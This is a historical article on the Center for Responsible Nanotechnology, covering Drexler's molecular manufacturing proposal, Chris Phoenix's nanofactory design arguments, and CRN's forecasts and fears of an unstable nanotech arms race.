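# The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and its forecasts of molecular manufacturing

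## Molecular manufacturing and the founding of CRN, 1986–2003

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) was a small volunteer organization in New York. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded it in December 2002 to prepare governments and the public for molecular manufacturing, in which programmed machines would build products, including more such machines, by placing molecules or atoms. Treder and Phoenix thought that a tabletop molecular factory might arrive within ten years, that its owner could make weapons as easily as household goods, and that the world was not ready for it. By early 2008 Treder had moved the expected dates back by about five years, and no such factory exists today.

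### Drexler's proposal

The physicist Richard Feynman speculated about building things atom by atom in a 1959 lecture, but the idea that CRN took up came from K. Eric Drexler, who began working on it as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1970s. He published a technical paper in 1981 and introduced the subject to general readers in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*. In that text, reprinted in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), Drexler used the term "bulk technology" for the way toolmakers have worked from the flint axe to the silicon chip. They chip, melt, pound or etch matter in bulk, and even a transistor of the mid-1980s held trillions of atoms. Molecular technology would instead handle atoms and molecules individually. Drexler used "nanotechnology" as another name for it (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre).

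Drexler's main evidence was the living cell. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, links amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies, much as a machine tool of the 1950s cut metal according to a punched tape. Programmable molecular machines therefore already exist. Drexler expected biochemists to learn to design new proteins and use them as the motors, bearings and arms of a first generation of artificial machines. Because protein fails when it dries out, freezes or cooks, he thought engineers would use these machines to build a second generation from tougher materials.

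The most important machine of that second generation was the assembler, a molecular-scale device that would position reactive molecules against a workpiece to bond atoms, a few at a time, into almost any stable pattern. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a description of the assembler as a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A tape behind the box would direct the arm, and conveyors would supply the molecules that the arm adds to the unfinished structure.

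One assembler could make only tiny things. A product of useful size would take many millions of them, so the assemblers would first have to build copies of themselves. Drexler imagined pumping them into a vat and growing a rocket engine there in less than a day, with almost no human attention. Using factories to make more factories is called exponential manufacturing. Capacity doubles at regular intervals, so thirty doublings turn one machine into about a billion.

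Drexler tried to anticipate objections. Quantum uncertainty blurs the position of electrons, but an atom's heavy nucleus keeps the atom as a whole fairly well in place. Heat jostles molecules, yet the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes fewer than one error in 100 billion operations, because enzymes correct mistakes along the way. He argued that evolution had never produced an assembler, however useful one might be, because it moves by small changes and an organism cannot shut down while it replaces the system that makes its proteins. These are good arguments that molecular machines can work, but weaker ones for assemblers, which Drexler himself wrote would "differ from anything found in cells". They also have no bearing on how soon anyone could build an assembler. Drexler's estimate was "within ten to fifty years", which from 1986 means between 1996 and 2036. He still thought that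 waiting to see would be reckless and could cost millions of lives.

Drexler's second important book, *Nanosystems* (1992), was his published MIT doctoral thesis. According to a history by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that he co-founded in 1986 to prepare society for such technologies, he now argued from known physics and chemistry as well as from the example of biology. He called the method exploratory engineering, which meant working out designs that natural law permits but that nobody yet has the tools to make. Drexler and others concluded that swarms of microscopic assemblers would be an inefficient way to make large objects, so he replaced them with the nanofactory, a proposed tabletop machine about the size of a microwave oven. Vast numbers of fixed assemblers inside it would turn pure industrial chemicals into tiny parts, which other machinery would join into full-size products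 of diamond and sapphire. In 1996 Foresight offered $250,000 to the first team to build both a working nanoscale robot arm and a nanoscale computing device, but nobody had claimed the prize twenty years later.

In *Engines of Creation* Drexler had warned that free-living self-copying machines might escape and consume the biosphere, a disaster that he and his circle called grey goo. By 1990 he considered such an accident very unlikely, because a replicator designed to live in a vat of special fluid could no more survive outdoors than a car could refuel itself from tree sap. According to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003), Robert Freitas, a theorist of medical nanotechnology, later calculated that the fastest conceivable replicators could destroy the biosphere in under three hours, but that their waste heat would reveal them at once. Replicators slow enough to avoid detection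 by their heat would need about twenty months, which leaves time for a defence. Neither argument rules out somebody building such a thing on purpose, and the arguments could not fully undo the harm that the image of grey goo had done among scientists. By Foresight's own account, scientists did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible, or the public to expect medical marvels that they saw no way to build.

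### How the word "nanotechnology" changed its meaning

Meanwhile, laboratories were learning to do simpler things at the same scale. The scanning tunnelling microscope, invented in 1981, was the first of the scanning probe microscopes, which use a very sharp tip to image surfaces and sometimes move single atoms on them. It let researchers see individual atoms, and in 1989 physicists at IBM used one to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. Chemists discovered new forms of carbon. People called all of this nanotechnology, and by 1992, according to Nanotechnology Now's *nanotechnology history*, Drexler was using the term "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish his own proposal.

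Government funding then established the broader meaning, as the historian W. Patrick McCray described in *Will Small be Beautiful* (2005). Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the US National Science Foundation, wanted a large research programme free of the more extravagant claims. He helped organize a workshop in 1997 and took a plan for about $500 million to the White House in March 1999. President Clinton announced a major increase in nanotechnology funding in January 2000, and Congress approved the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) with a first budget of $422 million. By 2004 federal agencies were giving out almost $1 billion a year. The official definition of nanotechnology was now research at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres that uses the novel properties of matter at that size. This included stain-resistant trousers and improved cosmetics, and McCray found few other products on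 sale in 2005.

Drexler had helped bring this about. He testified before Senator Al Gore's subcommittee in 1992, and McCray credits him and his allies with first bringing the subject to policymakers' attention. McCray also thinks Neal Lane, a physicist and senior science official, was borrowing directly from Drexler when he told a House subcommittee in 1998 about manufactured objects that might repair themselves. But the scientists who wanted the grants were careful to separate their work from Drexler's. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and one of the most persuasive witnesses for the NNI, told Congress in 1999 that Drexler's version would "always remain a fantasy".

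The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) used the word Drexler had popularised, but Foresight says that the large majority of its support did not go towards atomically precise manufacturing. A later article in The New Atlantis says that none of the federal research money did. Ed Regis, profiling Drexler for *Wired* in *The incredible shrinking man* (2004), called him an industry outcast. The New Atlantis's 2003 article attributed the hostility towards him partly to mainstream researchers' fear that talk of catastrophe would give their modest work a bad name, and partly to the fact that his designs crossed so many disciplines that few specialists were competent to judge them. It also gave a reason that his supporters could not put down to prejudice, which was that nobody knew how to make an assembler.

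The shared name also caused a practical problem, which CRN complained about on its website. Ordinary nanomaterials raise questions about toxic particles, which regulators can treat much like other chemical hazards, while molecular manufacturing, if it worked, would raise questions about arms races and economic upheaval. A single policy for "nanotechnology" would fit neither. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organization, later made the same distinction. Carbon nanotubes and tunnelling microscopes are nanotechnology in the broad sense, but nobody can programme them to manufacture full-size objects.

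In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing* (1995), Max Nelson and Calvin Shipbaugh of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization, called the field immature and its viability contested. They still thought that a careful feasibility assessment could guard against technological surprise from abroad. In 2003 Drexler's radical version of nanotechnology had no prominent advocate in Washington.

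### Two volunteers in New York

Treder and Phoenix set out to fill that gap. In the press release announcing its founding, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology described Treder, its president, as a business professional who had managed technology and communications companies, and Phoenix, its director of research, as an inventor and entrepreneur who had published on nanomedicine and nanomanufacturing. Neither claimed a post in a laboratory or in government. Phoenix described the Center's role as mainly educational, but the founders also promised to study the political, economic, military and humanitarian issues and to develop workable proposals.

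CRN was an affiliate of World Care, an international non-profit organization with charitable status under US tax law. "We have no paid positions", the founders told the writer Jamais Cascio, a member of a CRN task force, in an interview published as *Revolution in a Box* (2006). They had given their time to CRN in place of paying careers, and they used the interview to ask readers for donations. In November 2007 CRN's home page, *Nanotechnology Research*, still described the organization as wholly dependent on small grants and individual contributions. With so little money, CRN could not run experiments to test whether assemblers would work. It could write, speak and try to persuade, and it had already published a good deal within its first year.

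CRN's founders took a position between two camps. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* that researchers should give up nanotechnology because of what self-copying machines might do. Others saw no need for any control. In February 2003, in *Patchwork regulation of nanotech could be grave danger, warns CRN*, the Center rejected both courses and warned that uncoordinated rules might do more harm than the technology. One of its earliest papers explained this position by distinguishing two forms of the precautionary principle. CRN rejected the strict form, which forbids any action that might pose a risk, because it ignores the risks of doing nothing. It accepted the active form, which calls for the least risky feasible course.

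### The six positions

Early in 2003 the founders published six statements of what they believed. Treder went back over them one by one in *CRN at Five Years Old* (2008), and his comments show what each was meant to carry:

1. Nanotechnology, used well, can benefit everyone. Treder added that the benefits might not spread fairly unless people made certain choices, which he saw as part of the old argument over how far the state should intervene in markets.
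2. Unwise use can be very dangerous. The founders had in mind a new arms race, environmental damage, job losses and surveillance everywhere. They concluded that some worldwide restrictions would probably be necessary, one of their most disputed claims.
3. People can use nanofactories safely. CRN's suggestion was to distribute the machines widely, with technical restrictions built in.
4. Nobody can prevent the technology, so wise use depends on careful study. This was the reply to calls for a moratorium.
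5. Good use will take intelligent and prudent policy. The issues overlap too much for any simple solution, a free-for-all would be too risky, and governments must have rules and administrative systems in place before the technology is complete.
6. The situation is urgent, because "nanofactories may be developed within a decade".

Everything on this list except the date could be true of a technology a century away. Treder wrote that unless CRN could establish the urgency, people might regard the other positions as "only of academic interest", at least for a long time. The date matters because CRN wanted rules in place before the technology arrived. If an effective international agreement takes ten years to negotiate, governments would have to start immediately for a nanofactory ten years away, but could wait forty years and lose little if it were fifty years away. Treder conceded in 2008 that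 getting the rules in place beforehand was "arguably unachievable", but he thought the demand was worth repeating because it drew attention to how disruptive the technology could be.

A decade was at the short end of the estimates circulating at the time, several of which The New Atlantis collected in 2003. One expert put molecular manufacturing 20 or 30 years away, and the British Ministry of Defence did not expect any kind of nanotechnology to mature sooner than that. Freitas told one interviewer that his medical machines were at least 10 to 20 years away and gave another a figure of 40 years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the bolder forecasters, expected manufacturers to be using nanotechnology by 2019.

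Drexler's reasoning supported CRN's forecast less than it might seem. His range of 1996 to 2036 included the decade that CRN named, but also thirty other years. He held that commercial and military competition would eventually push technology to the limits of physical law, but, as the Foresight Institute summarizes his view, nobody can predict with confidence how, when or at what cost. This was a reason to expect molecular manufacturing eventually. To forecast it within a decade, CRN also needed an argument about how hard the engineering would be, starting with the first assembler, which nobody knew how to make.

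## How CRN thought a nanofactory could be built, 2003–2005

Chris Phoenix set out CRN's engineering argument in two papers. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), he assumed that one working molecular machine, which he called a fabricator, already existed, and asked how hard it would be to get from there to a tabletop factory. In *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (2005), he considered how the first fabricator might be built. Phoenix explained in an interview, Rawstern's *All About Bootstrapping* (2003), that a fabricator does the same kind of chemistry as Drexler's assembler but is simpler. It needs no onboard computer, because one computer can direct several thousand fabricators.

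The 2005 paper divides the work into three milestones:

1. Basic molecular manufacturing, in which a machine under digital control puts together precise molecular structures.
2. Exponential molecular manufacturing, in which such machines build more usable machines, so that output can grow to large quantities.
3. Integrated molecular manufacturing, in which machinery joins the tiny products into large ones. A nanofactory would do this.

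Phoenix hoped dividing the project into steps would make it look less forbidding. Phoenix said in CRN's press release, Treder's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2005), that it had seemed intimidating as a single challenge but that people could achieve it step by step.

### Three routes to the first tools

Phoenix thought that researchers had almost reached the first milestone. Liao and Seeman had published a DNA machine that builds any of several DNA strands, depending on which other strands the experimenter uses to programme it. Aono had moved single silicon atoms within a crystal and automated the process to make flat patterns. Oyabu and colleagues had removed single silicon atoms and put them back by mechanical force alone, but had not yet reported a pattern of several atoms. In each case the experimenters controlled which molecule reacted or where an atom went. But the products were short strands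 and flat patterns, and none of these products could make anything else.

Phoenix thought the easiest approach was to use polymers, chain molecules that can fold into a working shape as proteins do. Ribosomes already build proteins as chains. At each step the tool only has to add or withhold the next link at the end of the chain, so it does not need to be very stiff. Phoenix suggested controlling the sequence with molecular switches driven by light or electricity, which would be faster than feeding in DNA strands. He believed a modified version of Seeman's machine could build a copy of itself, and he called exponential manufacturing with polymers "a fairly small step" from existing methods.

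A tool working in a liquid might instead place small molecular blocks directly into a solid shape, with no folding. It would only need to be accurate enough to distinguish neighboring sites, and if the blocks were large, a fairly crude scanning probe microscope might be sufficient. Phoenix admitted that researchers had not studied this approach much, and that nobody had explored how a solid built this way could have moving parts.

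The most ambitious route uses a vacuum. Machinery holds every reactive molecule, so that none react by chance, and makes chemical bonds by pushing the molecules into place. This process is called mechanosynthesis. Its usual target is diamondoid, meaning diamond and similarly stiff carbon structures, which are very strong and have clean surfaces that might slide over each other with hardly any friction. In 2005 nobody had worked out and verified a complete set of reactions for building arbitrary shapes this way. The reactive tips of the tools would spoil if they touched a stray molecule, and adding one or a few atoms at a time would take an enormous number of operations.

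Phoenix saw these routes as points on a continuum and did not choose between them. He suggested that people might use a tool built in solution to start the vacuum chemistry. In May 2005 he followed up with a longer study, for which CRN had a grant from NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts. In its abstract, quoted in BizzBangBuzz's *Molecular Manufacturing At Hand* (2005), he wrote that it "has not been clear" how to design and build the first nanoscale tools, and he offered two ways to do so. According to Lewis (2009), a journal article on the field, both would use simple equipment to pick ready-made blocks out of solution and position them. The blocks might be DNA, protein or something similar, perhaps 5 nanometres across and containing thousands of atoms.

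In CRN's announcement of the study, which Bradbury posted as *Moving closer to "real" molecular manufacturing*, Phoenix called the development of the technology "relatively straightforward". But a companion paper he wrote with Tihamer Toth-Fejel, which Lewis also describes, left the main problem unsolved, which was how to make precise working modules somewhat under a micrometre in size. The modules would have to contain the machinery, so they were most of what a first fabricator would need. Starting from ready-made blocks brought Phoenix closer to chemistry that people could do, but he still had no way to build the machinery.

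### Why a smaller tool makes its own weight faster

The second milestone depends on speed. Phoenix considered a typical scanning probe microscope that weighs 2 kg, measures about 10 cm and adds ten carbon atoms a second to a workpiece. A carbon atom weighs about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kg, so 2 kg of carbon contains about 10²⁶ atoms. The microscope would need about 10²⁵ seconds, or about 300 million billion years, to add its own weight in carbon.

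Suppose the microscope were ten times smaller in every dimension. Its volume, and so its mass, would fall by a factor of 1,000. It would also work faster, since an arm one-tenth as long has one-tenth as far to go and can make ten times as many movements a second at the same speed. The tool now has a thousandth as much to make and makes it ten times as quickly, so the job takes one ten-thousandth of the time. If L is the length of the tool and T the time it needs to make its own mass,

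T ∝ L³ × L = L⁴

Shrinking the tool from 10 cm to 100 nanometres reduces its length by a factor of a million and the time it takes to place its own mass by a factor of 10²⁴, from 10²⁵ seconds to 10 seconds. A direct count gives the same answer, because the shrunken tool contains 10⁸ atoms and places 10⁷ atoms a second. Phoenix gave 100 seconds because he mistakenly started from 10²⁶. The error does not affect his argument, since he thought that a tool taking 1,000 or even 10,000 seconds would be well worth having. An inkjet printer takes about 10,000 seconds to print its own weight in ink.

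Ten million operations a second is about ten times the rate of the fastest known enzymes, although the arm would only have to move at 2 metres a second. The 2003 design is much less demanding because each fabricator places about 130,000 atoms a second.

However, the fourth power can mislead because it applies only if every tool adds one atom at a time, whatever its size. In an ordinary factory, big machines handle big parts. Drexler made a fairer comparison in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, where the parts shrink along with the machine. The smaller machine then gains only by making more movements per second, so a machine a million times smaller still produces about a million times more per unit of its own mass, but not 10²⁴ times more. Phoenix's fourth power is useful mainly for showing that a laboratory microscope could never make products in bulk,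 and that the first tools would have to build small tools.

Living things follow a similar trend. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle plotted reproduction time against mass for 126 species and found that it rises roughly as the fourth root of mass. By their formula, a bacterium takes about an hour to reproduce and a 10 kg organism about a year. Phoenix's factory would weigh nearly 10 kg but copy itself in less than a day, because its speed would depend on the size of the fabricators inside it and hardly at all on the size of the whole factory.

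### What doubling does

Under exponential manufacturing, a factory that copies itself in time d becomes 2^(t/d) factories after time t. The table compares copying times of one day and one hour.

| Factories wanted | Doublings | Copying in a day | Copying in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 10 | 10 days | 10 hours |
| About 1 million | 20 | 20 days | 20 hours |
| About 1 billion | 30 | 30 days | 30 hours |

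An ordinary industrial park or machine shop might take a month to a year to make the equivalent of itself. Freitas and Merkle calculated that at that rate a millionfold expansion would take 2 to 20 years, by which time the design might be obsolete and the investors would have lost patience.

The table leaves out raw materials and energy. Phoenix estimated that making 1 kg of product would take up to 250 kilowatt-hours, including cooling, so a one-gigawatt power station could supply enough energy to build about 12,000 8-kg factories a day. Going from half a billion factories to a billion in a day would take the output of about 42,000 stations, and doing it in an hour would take a million. Growth would therefore slow long before the thirtieth doubling, and by then it would matter little whether a factory could copy itself in a day or an hour. Phoenix partly allowed for this. He suggested solar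 collectors as a new source of power, and estimated that supplying the world's population would take a few months if the chemical feedstock was easy to make.

### Joining small parts into large products

One fabricator working at a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram, so the factory in the 2003 design would have more than 10¹⁷ fabricators working at once, each about 200 nanometres across.

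In each cycle, every fabricator would make one nanoblock, a block about the fabricator's own size. The block would have room for up to 1.4 billion atoms, enough for a simple computer processor. Small cranes would then put eight blocks together into a cube twice as wide, larger cranes would do the same with eight of those cubes, and so on. Phoenix took this idea, called convergent assembly, from Drexler and Merkle. Nineteen rounds would turn a 200-nanometre block into a cube 10.5 cm across, weighing up to 4 kg. A product could also unfold like a pop-up book after leaving the factory and become larger than the machine that made it.

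Drexler expected that two bare diamond faces would fuse on contact, but nobody had demonstrated a seamless joint, so Phoenix designed a mechanical one to hold the blocks together. Ridges on one face slide between the ridges on the other. Each ridge splits and spreads sideways until its scalloped edges grip its neighbour, and a tiny wedge drops into the gap to lock it. The van der Waals force, which attracts surfaces at very short range, supplies the pull, so a crane only has to bring the faces together. Phoenix calculated that the smallest useful version would keep about 47 per cent of the strength of solid diamond.

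Phoenix allowed three hours for making the nanoblocks and expected all the assembly to take a few seconds. He got the three-hour figure largely by taking Merkle's estimate for a different machine and assuming faster operation, and he called it "plausible, though not defensible". On these assumptions, a factory measuring 1 × 1 × 0.5 metres would produce 4 kg of diamondoid in three hours and a duplicate of itself in as little as fifteen. It would draw about 200 kilowatts and need a strong flow of coolant.

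### Spares for broken machines

Some of those 10¹⁷ fabricators would always be broken, because background radiation alone would disable some and the design has no means of repairing them. Following an estimate of Drexler's, Phoenix put the chance that radiation disables a given nanoblock in a year at about 0.00024. At that rate, a factory that needed every block to work would fail almost at once.

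His remedy was to use nine machines wherever eight were needed, so that a group fails only if at least two of its nine members fail. Nine machines make 36 possible pairs, so if each machine fails with a small probability q, the group's chance of failure is about 36q². This is lower than q as long as q is below about 3 per cent. If q is 0.00024, one level of spares reduces the chance of failure to about 2 in a million. Having nine such groups do the work of eight reduces it to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a third level reduces it to below 10⁻¹⁸.

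Three levels would have been enough on these numbers. Phoenix specified four, which adds about 60 per cent to the mass of the fabricators but leaves a margin in case radiation does ten times more damage than he assumed. The calculation depends on fabricators failing independently, but a single particle could destroy a spare along with its neighbours. Phoenix knew this, and assumed that moderate shielding would stop most such radiation. If it did not, he thought engineers could space the spares further apart.

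### From one fabricator to a factory

Phoenix's most important claim was that one fabricator could lead to a tabletop factory in about 40 days, "if every design works correctly the first time". The first fabricator would build a device with twice its capacity, which would build another twice as large again, and so on for about 60 steps. Early steps would take two cycles each. Later ones would take five or more, because the larger devices would also need to build computers, walls and spares. The total would be between 250 and 300 cycles, at three hours a cycle.

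Phoenix did not expect that, though he wrote that nobody could estimate with any certainty how long debugging would take. He thought engineers could design and simulate most of the factory beforehand, and that a fast building cycle would let them correct mistakes quickly, more like programmers than mechanical engineers. He was answering Kaehler, who had argued in 1996 that the need to test each new product would prevent any sudden jump in technology.

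By 2005 Phoenix had replaced convergent assembly with a simpler layout, which Lewis credits to John Burch and Drexler. The fabricators form a thin sheet with raw material on one side and build the product on the other, one layer at a time, so the factory no longer needs handling machinery in many sizes. The change improved the factory design but did not make it easier to build a fabricator.

### Widening the target beyond diamond

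The 2003 design depends on diamond. CRN was then using the phrase "limited molecular nanotechnology" for manufacturing based only on carbon lattices. In March 2004 Treder, in *Accurately Describing a Technology That Does Not Yet Exist*, announced a broader definition, which Phoenix developed in *Studying molecular manufacturing* (2004), an article for an engineering magazine. Any technology would now count as molecular manufacturing if it met five criteria:

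- **Digital operations.** Each step either succeeds or clearly fails, so all error-free copies of a design are identical.
- **Nanoscale construction.** The building blocks can form features between 1 and 100 nanometres in size.
- **Self-manufacture.** The things the system can make include devices that help to make its other products.
- **Programmable properties.** A designer can specify features at a higher level and get them without new chemical research each time.
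- **Low error rates.** Both the manufacturing process and the finished products work often enough to be useful.

Treder said recent work with DNA had prompted the change. Shih, Quispe and Joyce had just made a single DNA strand that folds itself into an octahedron. Treder thought that manufacturing with nucleic acids might soon meet all five criteria. He expected it to be a few orders of magnitude less powerful than diamondoid manufacturing, though still far ahead of existing industry. He acknowledged that no technology yet met all five criteria, although each was already true of some existing technology.

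The broader definition made an early arrival more likely, since several technologies could now satisfy it, but it also made the event less dramatic. Phoenix based his performance figures on diamond, and a factory that built with folded DNA would not produce lightweight aerospace parts. CRN could argue, as Phoenix did in 2005, that the weaker system would build tools for the stronger one, but nobody knew how long that extra step would take.

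Chemistry was also far from meeting the fifth criterion. Treder noted that one error in a thousand operations would be excellent for ordinary organic synthesis, and suggested that manufacturing might need between one in a billion and one in a trillion. If a nanoblock of 1.4 billion atoms were built one atom at a time, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 1.4 million mistakes. A rate of one in a billion would still average more than one mistake per block, while at one in a trillion about one block in 700 would contain an error.

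### How much of the argument holds without a fabricator

The physics in Phoenix's argument is fairly strong. Small machines work faster, spares greatly increase reliability, and a stiff enough structure can tolerate the shaking of its molecules by heat. Drexler calculated that a part with a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre would typically be displaced by about 0.014 nanometres at room temperature, when it could tolerate about 0.15 nanometres. Phoenix was more cautious in 2005, and wrote that nobody had yet studied how to design such parts into reliable machines and that scientists did not understand friction at this scale well.

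The chemistry is weaker, for reasons Drexler later explained well. Stiff carbon structures are easy to simulate because they hardly bend and small errors in the model do little harm, but they are among the hardest structures to make. Proteins and DNA are much easier to make, but their folding is harder to predict. Researchers therefore have to choose between designs they can calculate with confidence and designs they can build. Phoenix's 2003 paper gave detailed performance figures for a diamond factory that nobody could begin to build. The laboratory successes he cited in his 2005 paper included folded molecules, but nobody knew how to get from those to such a factory.

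Phoenix wrote in 2003 that he assumed a small programmable fabricator existed and did not consider the chemical operations in detail. He loosely had in mind a design by Merkle with perhaps half a billion atoms. A microscope placing ten atoms a second would need more than a year and a half to build it, working nonstop in an extremely clean vacuum and making almost no mistakes. Phoenix knew this was impractical, so he was interested in arrays of tiny probes and in larger building blocks.

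Phoenix acknowledged the gap. In *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, Treder's announcement of the 2003 paper for CRN, Phoenix said that building a fabricator "will require significant research and development", though he knew of no reason why it could not be done. He told Rawstern that the theory of fabricators was "still pretty embryonic". Early in 2005 he and Treder were more confident, telling Rawstern that the main breakthrough needed was "not in science, but in scientists", who had only to recognize how powerful the approach was. They expected the remaining work to be a very large engineering project. That is hard to reconcile with Phoenix's own list of unknowns from the same year, which included the basic reactions for the vacuum route.

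Phoenix therefore supported the claim that a factory could follow soon after the first fabricator, but left open when anyone would build that fabricator. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* similarly complains that Drexler's exploratory engineering gives little idea of how fast anyone will achieve what it describes. Phoenix wrote in 2005 that any estimate of the time and resources required "will necessarily be preliminary".

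A blogger writing as selenite0 (2004) disputed even the conditional claim, arguing that the basic design could work but would need a lot of supporting equipment and would not copy itself nearly so fast. Phoenix answered that the coolant would circulate through a large cooling plant, whose mass he had not calculated. He also argued that engineers could start on the factory before anyone had finished a fabricator, because they would have good simulations and could build in some margin. The blogger, unpersuaded, replied that a new factory drawing 200 kilowatts would be useless until it had its own power plant and cooling system, and that simulations would miss the "unknown unknowns" that cause most of the trouble in new technologies. The blogger also expected contaminated feedstock and stray fragments to cause faults, and the first self-copying factory to be slow and its products uncompetitive.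 Phoenix had a better argument, which he had already made in his first comments, that "even a year" would not be enough time to make policy. CRN's case for early rules would hold even if the interval between fabricator and factory were longer than 40 days, as long as it was shorter than the time governments would take to agree on what to do.

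## The arms race CRN feared and the controls it proposed, 2003–2006

CRN's founders worried most about war. They told Cascio in 2006 that a medium-sized country would become a superpower if it alone had molecular manufacturing, and that a nanofactory arms race "looks less stable than the nuclear arms race was". Treder had already explained why in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005). He credited mutually assured destruction and trade with preventing a third world war. Under mutually assured destruction, each side can still destroy the other after a surprise attack, while trade gives countries a reason to stay on good terms. He thought molecular manufacturing would weaken both.

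Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had made much of this argument before CRN existed, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper that Phoenix and Treder called the best on the subject. Gubrud used two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable when a country can gain a real advantage by building faster than its rival, and a crisis is unstable when a country can gain one by attacking first. He argued that molecular manufacturing would produce both kinds of instability. He also thought that artificial intelligence able to run factories and armies without people could create much the same dangers, even if assemblers proved unworkable.

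### Why a nanofactory arms race might be unstable

CRN's argument depended on five claims, about speed, secrecy, the first owner's lead, the temptation to attack first, and trade.

Treder expected nanofactories to speed up weapons development because engineers could build and test a prototype immediately. He thought a country could then produce vast numbers of an approved design overnight. Speaking to Cascio, he and Phoenix compared this to electronics, where a team may spend months on a chip whose design is permanent, because one mistake could cost millions of dollars, while one person can design a reprogrammable chip in a week or two. Cascio objected that design, scale and the need for power also slow ambitious projects. Treder and Phoenix replied that some projects would go faster than others, but that almost any would be quick by the standards of the time.

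Phoenix's energy estimate supports the claim about production, since a single large power station could supply enough energy to make nearly 100,000 one-kilogram weapons a day. The claim about design is weaker, because engineers can quickly test whether a machine works but cannot test a weapon against defences that an enemy has kept secret. Gubrud mocked military planners who assume that their own superweapons will work perfectly and that the enemy will behave as expected.

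Gubrud saw a further problem with fast production. If factories can copy themselves, each copying cycle a country loses puts it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. A country that starts a time s late, with factories that copy themselves in time d, is behind by a factor of 2^(s/d). Phoenix's factory would copy itself in about 15 hours, so starting a week late would put a country behind by a factor of more than 2,000. This gap lasts only while both countries are still doubling. Once a shortage of energy or materials stops the leader's growth, a rival with similar resources catches up about a week later. The short duration of the lead could make it more dangerous, since a government that knew its advantage would soon disappear would have a reason to use it.

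CRN had a better case on secrecy. Treder argued that other countries can track a nuclear weapons programme because it needs so much research and industry, but would find a nanofactory programme much harder to follow. A chapter on nuclear terrorism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) supports the first half of this argument, citing the US National Research Council's 2002 conclusion that the main obstacle to making a nuclear weapon was getting the nuclear material. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on uranium and plutonium. Phoenix suggested methanol as the raw material for a nanofactory, and inspectors could not keep track of methanol.

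Large-scale production would be easier to spot. A million of Phoenix's factories would draw about 200 gigawatts, the output of 200 large power stations. But a dozen would draw no more than a small industrial site, and at one copy every 15 hours they could become a million in about ten days, if the power were available. An observer who counted a rival's factories would therefore learn little about what it could have a month later. Gubrud was a little more hopeful. He thought countries could agree not to build the facilities needed for mass production and could let one another check. But he expected such an agreement to break down in a serious crisis if the parties were still threatening each other.

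According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix thought a government could do the research in perhaps ten years without anyone noticing, because it would not need the leading scientists whose silence might attract attention. Gubrud had expected the project to cost billions of dollars and thought it foolish to suppose that a small team could succeed soon.

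CRN believed that a sole owner of molecular manufacturing, if ruthless enough, would probably become the world's dominant power. Gubrud considered a decisive lead unlikely. He argued that the earlier a country wants the technology, the more it has to spend, so even a huge effort would give it a lead of only a few years. Other countries would still have nuclear weapons during that time, and a democratic government would probably be reluctant to attack a large power that had not provoked it. There is some precedent for this view, since the United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. CRN could have answered that the United States had few bombs and could not make thousands overnight. Gubrud nevertheless thought the fear of being left behind would be enough to start an arms race, whether or not anyone could gain a decisive lead.

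Treder argued that a country might attack first because it would not know what its rival had and would have very little time to respond if the rival attacked. He admitted that uncertainty might make governments more cautious instead. In the 2014 conversation, Phoenix added that attacking with such weapons would be much easier than defending against them, so a country might destroy a rival's technology, or force intrusive surveillance on the rival, before it could build a nanofactory.

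Ease of attack makes a crisis unstable, however, only if the attacker can also destroy the other side's means of retaliation. Nobody has a good defence against a large nuclear attack, yet the Cold War did not become a nuclear war, partly because each side could strike back. CRN's essays did little to show that an attacker could prevent retaliation, but Gubrud tried to. He argued that swarms of tiny sensors would find missile submarines wherever they hid, and that insect-sized devices might creep into a country and disable its weapons. He also argued that the two sides' machines would be so closely mixed in the oceans and in space that whoever gave the order first could hit everything at once. This advantage would grow as the number of machines rose and the distances between them shrank.

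Gubrud also saw reasons to doubt this, because nanoscale machines would be vulnerable to radiation and a threatened nuclear power could build tens of thousands more warheads with ordinary technology. He wrote that large numbers of nuclear weapons "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent", but he did not trust governments to stay calm in a confrontation on that scale.

The claim about trade is the weakest. Treder pointed out that the steel industry was then worth over $700 billion a year and the semiconductor industry over $150 billion, and that China relied on more than $40 billion a year in foreign investment. If every country could make what it needed from local materials, much of this would disappear, along with a reason to keep the peace. Gubrud made the same point and added that countries would begin to compete for the seabed, Antarctica and space just as they stopped needing one another's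 goods.

But trade did not prevent war in 1914, when Britain and Germany were major trading partners. A country that can make cheap energy and strong materials at home also has less reason to fight over oil fields. Trade would not end altogether either, because Phoenix and Treder themselves expected design to remain a large part of the cost of products, and countries could still sell designs to each other. CRN's case depends much less on trade than on whether a country could hide its capacity to build weapons and whether a first strike could prevent retaliation.

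### Why CRN did not ask for a ban

Bill Joy's remedy for such dangers was to give up the technology. *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2003) explained why CRN disagreed. It argued that the strict form of the principle would stop almost all science, because research into unsolved questions always carries some risk. It also named three risks of doing nothing: pressing problems might go unsolved, less responsible people might develop the technology instead, and the world might not understand it well enough to deal with them.

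CRN accepted the active form. His example of it was the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage.

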